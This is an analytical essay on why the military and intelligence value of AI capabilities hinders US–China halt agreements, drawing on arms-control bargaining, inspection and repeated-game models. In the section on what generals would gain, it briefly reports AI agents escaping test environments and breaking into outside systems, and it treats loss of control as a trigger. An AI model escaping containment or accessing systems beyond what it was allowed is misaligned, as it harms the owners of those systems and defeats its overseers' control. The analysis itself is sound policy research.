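# Military and strategic value as an obstacle to AI halt agreements

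## What a halt trigger is and why armed forces want what it forbids

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached. Companies train such models on specialised chips, which perform an enormous number of arithmetic operations over weeks or months, adjusting the model until it can write software, reason through problems and carry out long tasks. Engineers count those operations in FLOP (floating-point operations), and the total measures the computing power, or compute, used to train a model.

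In a halt agreement, states agree to stop or slow the training of more capable AI models, either immediately or when a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. Supporters of a halt fear that AI systems will escape human control, that terrorists will misuse them, or that the race to build them will end in war. But armed forces and intelligence services want several of the abilities that might trigger a halt.

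Proposals differ in how much they would stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses "Halt" for a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems, which might last decades. It distinguishes this from an "Off Switch", the technical and legal machinery that would let governments stop on demand, and calls for governments to build that machinery first. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses "pacing" for a milder measure in which companies run frontier research below its maximum speed, for example under a cap on the compute they use for it, but go on deploying AI. A defence ministry could keep buying and using AI under pacing, but might have to give some up under a full moratorium.

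Agreements can also start in different ways. An immediate ban stops training on the day it enters into force. A fixed limit on computing power forbids any training run above a set number of operations, whatever the finished model can do. A capability trigger leaves training legal until a model shows a specified ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws on its own. Much of its appeal is that governments that doubt the danger give up less today.

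A trigger based on an ability requires somebody to test for that ability. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would ideally have tied permission to an approved argument that a system is safe. They settled for a compute limit as a stand-in because the field understood AI safety too poorly for anything better. Inspectors can check compute, with difficulty, from chips and records of their use. To check a capability, they must be sure they have the right model, test it without exposing either side's secrets, and have a test that works. Scher and Thiergart judged the science of such tests to be in its early stages. A military programme that wanted to keep an ability could also choose not to show it.

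### A specimen clause

The draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a halt trigger. Its Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and leaves those below 10^22 FLOP alone. A state must report each run between those limits in advance to the treaty's agency, the ISIA, hand over the training code, and supply copies of the partly trained model on request. If monitoring then "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can order a pause until it deems it safe to continue.

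The article does not define "worrisome", so the trigger depends on the judgement of the agency's officials rather than a test score. The order can also cover a whole class of training runs, so a discovery in one country could stop a programme in another. A defence ministry would be handing a great deal of control to an international body.

Article IV lets the treaty's Executive Council authorise exceptions, by a two-thirds vote, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the agency's head considers safe. None of the named examples is military. A military exemption is a clause or practice that leaves defence or intelligence programmes outside an agreement. Anyone seeking one under this treaty would have to win that vote.

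The clause is more useful as an example of wording than as a complete agreement, because the draft also bans training runs above a low fixed ceiling. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, some twenty times that ceiling. The power to pause therefore applies only to runs that are small by current standards. A treaty built around a trigger would instead let frontier training continue until the trigger fired.

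### What a general or a spy chief would gain

The military value of a capability is how much it adds to what a state can already do to fight, deter or spy. Six candidate triggers come up repeatedly, and their military value varies a lot.

- Cyber attack: a model that finds and exploits software flaws unaided would let an intelligence service enter more foreign networks than its supply of skilled hackers allows.
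- Automated AI research, the use of AI models to build more capable ones: a government that had it could reach every other ability on this list sooner than its rivals.
- Strategic planning: a commander could compare more courses of action, worked out in more detail, before the enemy moved.
- Help with biological weapons: a major power with its own laboratories and scientists would probably gain little beyond a better idea of what to defend against.
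- Self-replication, meaning that a model copies itself to new machines without help: a spy service could plant software that spreads through an enemy's network and survives after its operators lose contact.
- Loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it: a general gains nothing from a weapon that nobody can aim.

The same event could set off both a trigger that every government has reason to accept and one that its intelligence service would resist. Parrack lists incidents from the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped their test environments, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. A safety researcher sees a loss of control in these incidents, but a spy chief may see agents that can break into systems unaided and only need to be made obedient.

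A capability's military value to a state is also distinct from the harm the state suffers if others hold it. Governments' public warnings are mostly about the harm. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) cites an April report in which the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away. Such a warning is as much a reason to speed up a national programme as it is to ban the capability.

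A state's interest in limiting a capability depends on both how much the capability is worth to it and how dangerous it would be in other hands. If the capability is dangerous but worth little to the state, as may be true of help with biological weapons, the state should welcome a limit. If it is both dangerous and valuable, as with cyber attack, the state would prefer a limit that binds everyone else but not itself. Barnett and Scher list as an open research question which dangerous capabilities a government will want to control alone, and the answer affects which limits states would accept.

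### Three claims about the obstacle

To call military value an obstacle to a halt is to run together three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

1. States will refuse to sign. A government that expects a capability to bring victories or secrets will reject an agreement that takes it away.
2. States will sign only with an exemption. Companies would stop, and defence and intelligence programmes would carry on.
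3. States will sign and then break out. Breakout means resuming forbidden work, secretly or openly, to gain a lead before the other side can respond.

The first claim is the most common. When Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit in September 2026, Volz and Metz (2026) reported in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that expectations of a serious accord were low, since the United States and China both regard the race as decisive for military, technological and economic advantage. Scher and Thiergart worry more about the third claim. They assume that governments are willing to sign, but still see a substantial risk of defection because some may expect to benefit strategically from violating the terms.

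Different evidence would support each claim. Refusal would be visible in negotiations and an exemption in the treaty's text, while a secret breakout may not be discovered until it has succeeded. If a great power gave up a weapon it valued under a treaty that did not exempt its own forces, that would be strong evidence against the first two claims. It would be only weak evidence against the third unless the power also complied for years.

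### Who leads, and by how much

The United States leads China in AI. In the newest estimate, dated 12 November 2026, the writer Dan Wang puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, with roughly seven times as much compute, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Other estimates in months are similar. In October, the former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan put the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In May, the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range from four to fourteen.

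The performance gap between American and Chinese models looks different in percentages. Stanford's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March (Business Today, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) puts the gap at around 3%.

The two kinds of figure conflict less than they seem to, because a 3% gap in scores can also be a gap of several months. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, gives scores on Epoch AI's capability index of 163 for the American model Claude Fable 5 and 158 for the Chinese model Kimi K3, a difference of about 3%. On the same index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, a rise of 24 points in 29 months. At that pace, a five-point gain takes about six months. Progress has been faster since then, and at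 the newer pace the same gain takes a little over four months.

The American lead looked wider in cyber attack, where the military value is plainest. British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with the strongest American models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test simulated a 32-step break-in to a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the models tried to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the scores on that test overstate what any of these models could do against an alert opponent. Still, Kimi K3 completed the whole break-in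 once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Its maker also planned to let anyone download the model, which extends the worry from a rival state to criminals and terrorists.

The United States says it will stay ahead in AI. "We're gonna keep it that way," President Trump said of the American lead in July, according to IANS's *US ahead of China in AI* (2026). A leading country would naturally fear losing its lead in a freeze. In *As the world debates the risks of AI*, one scholar described the American lead to Chan and Castillo (2026) as "narrow and fragile," and such a lead would not survive much cheating.

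The usual estimates of China's lag are a poor guide to that danger. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that they measure how long ago the American frontier was where China is now. An American president considering a slowdown needs to know how long China would take to reach today's frontier. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how the gap would change if the United States slowed down. China developed part of its capability itself and got part from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The larger the part that comes from the United States, the more an American slowdown would slow China as well. Nobody knows how large that part is, and SCSP concedes that benchmark scores cannot separate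 the two.

Parrack thinks pacing would still be safe for the United States, because its real advantage is in compute, which he puts at about nine to one. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many of them in its economy and armed forces, with several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker.

The same argument gives China reason to be suspicious. If a halt froze training but not deployment, the two countries would compete on how much AI they could run, and China has far fewer chips. A capability trigger adds a problem of timing. The United States will probably reach the forbidden ability first, so the halt would begin when an American model had it and no Chinese model did. Unless the agreement let China catch up to that level, China would be giving up an ability its rival had already built.

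China may nevertheless have reasons to accept a halt. Wang expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to American ones, and a country that expects to fall further behind may do better under a freeze than in a race. The analyst Kyle Chan told a committee of the US Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout industry and public services rather than build artificial general intelligence. A stop at the frontier would leave most of that programme intact. He added that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence, and they would be the ones to object.

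### What the evidence can show

The United States and China have no halt agreement to study, so the evidence on the three claims is indirect. Formal theory can identify the conditions under which a promise to stop is worth keeping, but whether those conditions hold depends on quantities nobody has measured well, such as how fast a country that cheated would pull ahead. The history of weapons limits is evidence of what governments actually chose. It can show that great powers sometimes give up useful weapons, although warships are easier to count than AI training runs.

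Treaties and statutes show what governments were willing to put in writing about their defence programmes, but not whether they comply. Spending and operations are better evidence of what governments want, because they require governments to commit resources. But a state that buys a capability freely while its rival does the same might give it up if the rival would too. Military trials can test whether the capability's value is real or only assumed, though armed forces choose which trials to publish. The diplomatic record shows which offers each side has accepted or rejected, and surveys and expert assessments can identify dangers that people in both countries fear. Draft treaties show how far their designers have got in answering military objections, but a draft that no government has endorsed is weak evidence that one would sign it.

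## Theory: when rivals can limit a weapon both want

If two rivals each double their missile forces, both are poorer and neither has gained on the other. They could have agreed not to build the missiles and kept the same relative power, while spending less and risking less destruction if they ever fought. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin based arms control on this kind of reasoning in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). In their definition, which Michael Krepon reproduces in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, in "minimizing the costs and risks of the arms competition", and in containing any war that breaks out.

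The argument does not require rivals to trust each other. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005, first published in 1960) points to the pause in nuclear testing at the time of writing. The two sides had no treaty and no inspectors, but each probably refrained from testing because the other would resume if it did. Schelling also thought that open distrust might help, since governments that pretend to trust each other find it harder to see what they have in common.

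So the military value of a capability is a reason to refuse a limit only to the extent that the value remains once the rival has the capability too. A better planning tool gives a commander less of an edge over an opponent who has the same tool. But an American espionage model that can break into a third country's networks is just as useful to the United States if China has an equally good one. Intelligence services therefore have less to gain from mutual restraint than armies do.

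Sceptics doubt that a hostile government would ever make the trade. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) ridicules the idea that such opponents would limit "capabilities they deem critical to their political goals". This is a good objection where a government needs the weapon to change the status quo by force, but a weaker one where it wants the weapon mainly because its rival is building one. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) raises a different problem. It finds that states often negotiate to gain an advantage, seeking limits that hurt the other side more, and the other side may refuse to sign.

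### Terms come before enforcement

Rivals who both prefer a treaty to a race may still want different treaties. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, therefore splits cooperation into two phases. States first bargain over terms, then enforce them by watching for cheating and threatening to retaliate.

A halt could freeze training today, with American models some months ahead of Chinese ones, or it could let both countries train up to a common level and stop there. Even if both governments preferred either halt to an unlimited race, the United States would favour the early freeze and China the common level, and each might hold out in the hope that the other gives way. Perfect inspection would not settle where to stop, so the two governments would have to bargain over that before they could turn to enforcement.

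Fearon models the holding out as a war of attrition, in which delay costs both sides and the first to give up concedes the better deal. If neither concedes at once, the average wait is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x − y is the difference in value between the two deals, r is the yearly rate at which governments discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ are each side's yearly losses without a deal. In Fearon's example the difference between the deals is 1, each side loses 5 a year, and the discount rate is 10%. The average wait is then one year. If each side lost only 0.5 a year, it would be ten. Governments that see little danger in the race can afford to wait, and the trigger capability may arrive before they have agreed on anything.

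A longer-lasting agreement can also be harder to reach. If governments expect the terms to bind them for decades, they have more reason to hold out for good ones. Fearon shows that when governments expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce but can take longer to sign. By this logic, a two-year slowdown should be easier to negotiate than the decades-long moratorium that Barnett and Scher describe.

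The country in the lead may be the one that holds out for better terms. According to War on the Rocks, American leaders early in the Cold War sought agreements that would preserve their nuclear lead, which a freeze at almost any moment would have done. They were in no hurry to accept anything less. Fearon quotes a 1955 memo in which John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American arms output indefinitely, and that superior military potential gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". An American official who expects China to stay short of chips could make the same argument about AI today.

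Fearon finds that lopsided agreements between equally powerful states are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse deal has less to lose by reneging. In some disputes, a state may reject any terms because it fears that an agreement would strengthen its rival, and that the rival would later use that strength to threaten it. This is a commitment problem. The rival's promise of restraint isn't credible, because the rival will later gain by breaking it. A freeze might create such a problem if it left one country with models able to do AI research, since that country could restart much faster than the other.

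If Fearon is right, a lack of serious talks between governments is also hard to interpret. The governments may think no agreement could be enforced, or one of them may expect better terms later. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, likewise puts the reasons adversaries negotiate at all ahead of the technical problem of enforcement.

### Why inspection can defeat an agreement

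Once two states agree on terms, each needs to know that the other is complying. They could send inspectors, but the state being inspected may fear that the inspectors will also spy. In Fearon's account, Nikita Khrushchev replied "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese" when the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied that American inspectors would spy.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control agreements are rare. An agreement would save both sides the money they waste on arming, and a state can prove that it has not cheated by letting inspectors in. Their formal model has two states, one that might arm and one that inspects it, and runs over repeated rounds.

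1. The inspector either takes costly action, such as war or a build-up of its own, or offers a settlement of the issues in dispute.
2. The other state decides whether to open itself to inspection, and accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If it accepts, it chooses whether to arm anyway. An attempt costs k and succeeds in that round with probability λ.
4. The inspector detects an attempt with probability τ, which is higher if the other state is open to inspection.
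5. Whatever else the inspectors see may improve their own country's chances in a war or an arms race.

Without a deal, one state arms and the other may respond, and both bear the cost. A deal saves that cost. Call the saving S, and use it to reward the state that refrains from arming. Call G the amount by which being newly armed is better for that state than being caught and punished. With δ as the weight on next round's payoffs, secret arming does not pay if

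δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Military value enters through G. Without discounting, if S is 2, k is 0.2, λ is 0.1 and G is 10, inspectors need to catch at least a third of attempts in each round. If G doubles to 20, they need to catch 89%. These numbers are invented, but in general, the more a weapon is worth, the larger the share of attempts inspectors need to catch.

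If inspection teaches the inspector enough to win a war or an arms race, the inspector will break the deal. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspector gains by attacking. If no level of openness meets both conditions, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

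In the model, if inspection reveals nothing except compliance, some agreement is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With good enough inspection, a state would detect its rival's cheating as soon as it would have detected open arming, and could respond just as well, so the agreement leaves it no worse off. Military value therefore prevents an agreement in this model only when the weapon is so valuable that an agreement would require more inspection than the inspected state can safely allow.

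Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq between 1990 and 2003, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. In Iraq, the office responsible for hiding weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without also learning about his security. Between the wars, governments limited large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but failed to limit aircraft and armies. In the 1980s, Soviet and American negotiators agreed to ban a class of missiles after redesigning inspections to expose fewer secrets. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of the arming the trade-off caused.

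Fearon accepts that poor monitoring hindered arms control in the 1950s but thinks bargaining mattered more. In his account, Dulles backed a proposal for mutual overflights mainly to relieve public pressure while the United States continued an arms race it was winning. Coe and Vaynman reply to such arguments that even a government determined to gain superiority should want it at the lowest cost. This is true only if the rival will concede superiority in a treaty, which the Soviet Union had little reason to do. If Fearon is right about Dulles, better inspection technology would not have produced an agreement in 1955, and it may not produce one on AI.

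### Placing AI among other technologies

How much inspectors need to see, and how much their inspections expose, depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes technologies along two dimensions.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. A battleship does not look like a cargo ship, but a military drone may look just like a commercial one.

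Integration is how widely a technology is used in the armed forces and the civilian economy. Nuclear technology has a few important uses and is separate from other technologies, so nuclear inspectors learn little about tanks or aircraft. Aerial drones have many military and commercial uses, so an inspector in a drone factory could learn about products the treaty does not cover.

Vaynman and Volpe sort 24 weapons technologies by these measures. The worst combination is a technology that is both hard to distinguish and widely integrated. They call this a "dead zone" because inspectors need to look closely, but letting them do so is too risky for states. They place cyber weapons, motor vehicles, recent drones, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970 in this group. Almost all attempts to limit these technologies failed. The exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has major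 verification problems. Nuclear technology is also hard to distinguish but is little integrated, and states did accept intrusive inspection of it. The pattern is only suggestive, because Vaynman and Volpe sorted the technologies themselves and some groups contain very few cases.

Cyber tools clearly belong in the dead zone. A model that finds a software flaw for a company to repair can find the same flaw for a spy to exploit. Satellites cannot detect the difference, and converting the tool takes only a new instruction. The same tool also works on the software that runs banks, power stations and armies.

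Planning software belongs there too, but mainly because of what an inspection would expose. The program that schedules a retailer's lorries may be much the same as the one that schedules an army's. The military version is identifiable by its data, which includes the units, their locations, and the order in which they would move. An inspector could therefore confirm its purpose only by reading something close to a war plan.

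Frontier training is harder to classify. Nobody can tell a civilian training run from a military one by looking at the chips, and the finished model may serve both purposes. But the run needs an expensive concentration of chips and electricity that few organisations can assemble. In that respect training resembles the production of nuclear material, although the models it produces are as widespread as motor vehicles. Training therefore sits near the edge of the dead zone, and it will move further in if cheaper methods let more organisations train powerful models at ordinary sites.

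Vaynman and Volpe themselves expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". But their 24 technologies do not include AI, and they leave out technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, so their forecast is an extrapolation. It also concerns limits on military uses of AI, whereas a halt agreement could cover civilian uses too. Coe and Vaynman observe in a footnote that the powers between the wars could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have spared inspectors from telling military ones from civilian ones. The civilian economy would then have had to do without lorries. A limit on all AI training above a set size would also remove the need to tell military from civilian work, but with less disruption, because people could go on using existing models.

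A capability trigger brings the difficulty back, because a rival who sees a model's score on a cyberattack test learns how good the weapon is.

### Inspecting a shared data centre

A hypothetical data centre has 100,000 chips. A company uses 80,000 to run a public chatbot, and an intelligence agency rents the other 20,000 to sift intercepted messages and search foreign software for flaws. A halt agreement forbids training runs above a set number of operations, and the rival state wants to know that neither tenant is carrying out such a run.

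Satellites and electricity records would show how big the building is and how hard the chips are working, but not what they are computing. Full access to the chips' memory and records would show that, but it would also show the rival which of its networks the agency had entered and which flaws the agency knew about. The rival could fix those flaws within days.

The obvious compromise is to keep inspectors out of the agency's hall. This is in practice a military exemption, so the number of chips in the hall matters. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 20,000 chips could repeat the training of GPT-4 (about 2.1 × 10^25 operations) in a month, while 500 chips would take more than three years. The agency could therefore move to a small separate building, where inspectors would check only that the power supply was too small for more chips. The agency would lose most of its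 computing power, and how strongly it objected would depend on how useful that power was.

Another option is to measure less. For the missile ban of the 1980s, American officials devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles. In a data centre, a sealed device might record only how much data passes between large groups of chips. Training a big model usually needs thousands of chips constantly exchanging data, while answering users' questions needs only small groups of chips. The device could report just once a month whether traffic had passed a limit, to avoid revealing surges of activity during a crisis.

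This would catch a crude violation but would be less effective against training methods in which a model generates and grades huge numbers of answers, since much of that work looks like ordinary use. The agency would also suspect that the device was there to spy on it. A neutral inspectorate might ease that suspicion, but Coe and Vaynman note that the United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection team in Iraq. Still, inspection only has to make discovery likely enough that attempting a forbidden run is not worth the risk.

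### Where the models fit badly

Coe and Vaynman assume that once a state has armed successfully, everyone knows it, because the state will reveal its new strength to get a better settlement. This assumption fits missiles, but a cyber weapon is often most valuable while it is secret, since the victim can repair a flaw once it learns of it. A state that cheated successfully could hide it for years, so agreements on cyber tools should be even harder to sustain than the model implies.

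The model also treats arming purely as an expense. Training frontier AI is expensive too, but companies do it to make money, and governments expect it to make their economies grow. A halt would sacrifice some of that income, which would reduce the saving that gives governments a reason to comply. A government that expected large economic gains from AI might see no saving at all.

These models fit worst when the danger comes from the technology itself. They assume that successful cheating leaves a state better off and its rival worse off, but if the forbidden system might escape its makers' control, the cheating state could be harmed too. Suppose a government values the lead it would gain by cheating at 10 and its own destruction at minus 1,000. Cheating has a negative expected value once the government puts the chance of destruction above about 1%. A government certain of disaster would hold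 back without a treaty, and one that dismissed the danger would behave as the models predict. The difficult case is when two governments have different estimates between these extremes, because the more optimistic one is tempted to cheat and both bear the risk.

Schelling suggested a more useful approach here, which is to ask which inventions both sides wish had never occurred and then look for ways to undo their effects by agreement. When both sides would rather an invention didn't exist, a government has a reason to share its evidence of the danger, because a frightened rival is less likely to build it. This removes some of the conflict between inspection and secrecy, but not all of it, because a full account of how a model escaped also reveals what it can break into.

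## Theory: why the temptation to break a halt is greatest when its trigger fires

Governments would sign a conditional halt before it required them to give anything up. While a model that can break into foreign networks unaided is still years away, a defence ministry can promise to stop when one appears without losing anything it has, because no unit trains with such a model and no war plan depends on it. The ministry has to keep that promise once a laboratory shows that the ability exists. By then it has seen the model work and may be only months from using it.

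An early signature is therefore weak evidence of what a government will do later. Fearon shows in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that when a government can say anything without penalty, it will announce whatever suits it, so its rival learns nothing from the announcement. A government that meant to break a halt would sign one anyway, if only to slow the other side. It would be less willing to declare its chips and admit inspectors years before the trigger fires, so a rival could learn more from those steps.

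### Closing windows

Even a sincere signatory may break its word when the balance of power is shifting. Fearon shows that a commitment problem can then cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. Nobody can hold the rising state to the terms it offers today, so the weakening state may attack while it still can. It fears a later attack less than the terms it would have to accept from a stronger rival. In 1914, German leaders watched Russia's army grow. Russia might have gained by promising restraint in the Balkans, but the promise was hardly worth making because nobody could have enforced it on a stronger Russia.

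Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift in power must be. Bargaining breaks down when the shift from one period to the next is bigger than what the two sides save by not fighting. In a simple case with patient governments, the condition is

Δ × (1 − k) > k

where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning a war and k is the share of the prize that the war destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. A gradual shift is less dangerous, because no single step is worth a war.

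Fearon and Powell's reasoning about war also applies to a halt, because a government that breaks one is acting now to secure something it expects to lose by waiting. When the trigger fires, the leading country has an ability that its rival lacks and may soon copy or steal. If the leader stops, it gives up the months in which the ability is worth most. Its rival worries that the leader will continue in secret and get too far ahead to catch. Powell's condition also suggests that some triggers create a stronger temptation than others. Automated AI research could shift power very quickly, while better planning software would probably do so slowly enough for the two sides to adjust.

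Fearon mentions that the rising state can remedy the problem by giving away some of its new strength, as European powers did when they let rivals take territory to match their own gains. Letting the rival train AI systems up to a common level before a halt would do the same. Fearon also doubts that the advantage of moving first often rules out every bargain. Even in July 1914, he finds no leaders who thought that one side would want to attack whatever the diplomats arranged. More often, the advantage shrinks the set of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. The timing problem should likewise make a halt harder to agree on and keep, but not impossible.

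### When compliance pays

A halt is a repeated game because its parties must keep deciding whether to comply. Suppose two governments make this choice in each period. Each receives C if both comply and P if both race. A government that breaks out alone receives D for one period, after which its rival stops complying and both race from then on. The discount factor d is again the weight on the next period's payoffs.

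1. Complying for ever is worth C + dC + d²C + …, which adds up to C / (1 − d).
2. Breaking out is worth D now and P in every later period, or D + dP / (1 − d).
3. Complying is at least as good as breaking out when

d ≥ (D − C) / (D − P)

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each government and mutual racing is worth 1. While the capability is still crude, breaking out alone is worth 5, and a government will comply only if its discount factor, d, is at least 0.5. If the capability matures and its military value raises the payoff from breaking out to 21, the threshold rises to 0.9. A government with a d of 0.8 would therefore keep the halt in the early years and break it later, even though its d had not changed.

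The value of d depends partly on inspection, because a period is the time the rival takes to notice a breakout and respond. For a government that discounts the future at 10% a year, d is about 0.99 if the response takes a month, 0.91 if it takes a year and 0.83 if it takes two. With a prize of 21, the halt just holds if the response takes a year, but fails if it takes two.

Both governments can also foresee the rise in D. If they are certain that the halt will fail next year, a government that complies this year gets 3 and then a race, while one that breaks out gets 5 and then the same race. Each would therefore rather break out this year, and the same reasoning then applies to the year before. A conditional halt is partly protected from this unravelling, because there is no ban to break until the trigger fires. But a government that expects the halt to fail can still stockpile chips and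 prepare a hidden data centre.

If a breakout brings a permanent lead, the government that breaks out gets D in every period, so no value of d makes compliance worthwhile as long as D exceeds C. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The one who is shot cannot retaliate, so how often they expect to meet makes no difference.

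Fearon himself doubts that AI will put great powers in this position. He argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI will not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Nobody could rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect them from networks. If he is right, even a country far behind in AI could still retaliate against a rival's breakout. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A president who wrongly expected a permanent lead would be just as tempted to break a halt as one who was right.

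Fear of the technology works in the other direction. Suppose that a breakout has a probability q of ending in disaster, for instance through loss of control, and that the disaster costs the state 39. With a prize of 21, the expected value of breaking out is

21 × (1 − q) − 39 × q = 21 − 60q

This falls to 3, the value of restraint, when q is 0.3. At that point the government has no reason to break out, however little it cares about the future. The same threshold applies if both the lead and the disaster would be permanent.

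| Value of a successful breakout | Believed chance of disaster | Lowest d at which compliance pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 21 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 21 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| 21 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 21 | 0.3 | any |

A modest fear of disaster does little to deter a breakout, as the third row shows. The required fear also grows with the prize. If a successful breakout were worth 40, q would have to reach 0.47. How strongly American and Chinese leaders believe in such a disaster is an empirical question.

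### Models of an AI race

Published models of the race differ mainly over whether breaking out is worth more than mutual restraint. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), two countries choose once, simultaneously, between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The prize is artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The countries speed up if being first is worth more than the perceived risk. If the risk is greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country is certain to succeed, so neither can choose a halt and the model bears more on pacing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that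 risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reject the prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), they argue that a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is so dangerous that each country would rather stop if the other stops. In the notation above, C is larger than D. This makes the race a trust dilemma, in which both stopping and both racing are stable outcomes. That follows easily if the race is as dangerous as they assume, but a hawkish official would dispute that it is. In his 1995 article, Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to reach the better outcome of such a game if coordination were their only problem, since they could simply talk. So if Katzke and Futerman have the preferences right, an agreement should be fairly easy to reach once both governments share their view of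 the danger.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put numbers on the choice. They study AI chips with a built-in security processor that could prove to a foreign government how the chips were running, or block forbidden uses. If mutual compliance is worth 1, a halt is stable when

V × (1 − p) × w < 1

Here V is the value of winning the race, p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first country to cheat wins. If V is 1.5 and p is 0.1, cheating is worthwhile only if w is above 0.74, and fast detection should keep w much closer to one half. But if V is 2 and p is still 0.1, cheating is worthwhile once w passes 0.56. V and w are both likely to rise as the trigger approaches.

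At Aarne and Petrie's own example values, a country with an 80% chance of winning the race would refuse to join an agreement, though they suggest it might join. It would join only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. They count defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, but concede that most states would prefer defeat to catastrophe, which makes cheating more tempting than their formula suggests. If one country found a way round their proposed chips, which block forbidden training, its rivals' chips would still be restricted, and the cheat would pull ahead faster than under an agreement that relied on inspection alone.

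*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which a country with a large lead is happy to pause, but a country far behind is tempted to cheat and catch up by cutting corners. The paper assumes that a country which races to superintelligence and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the rivals are level, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure what success requires, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause holds only if each government considers a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. That threshold falls to about 0.8 when there is more doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

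In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader is happy with a mutual pause because it only makes the race slower and safer. Somebody still wins afterward, probably the leader. A halt that took the capability away from everyone would deprive the leader of its expected victory, so the model gives little reason to think the leader would accept one.

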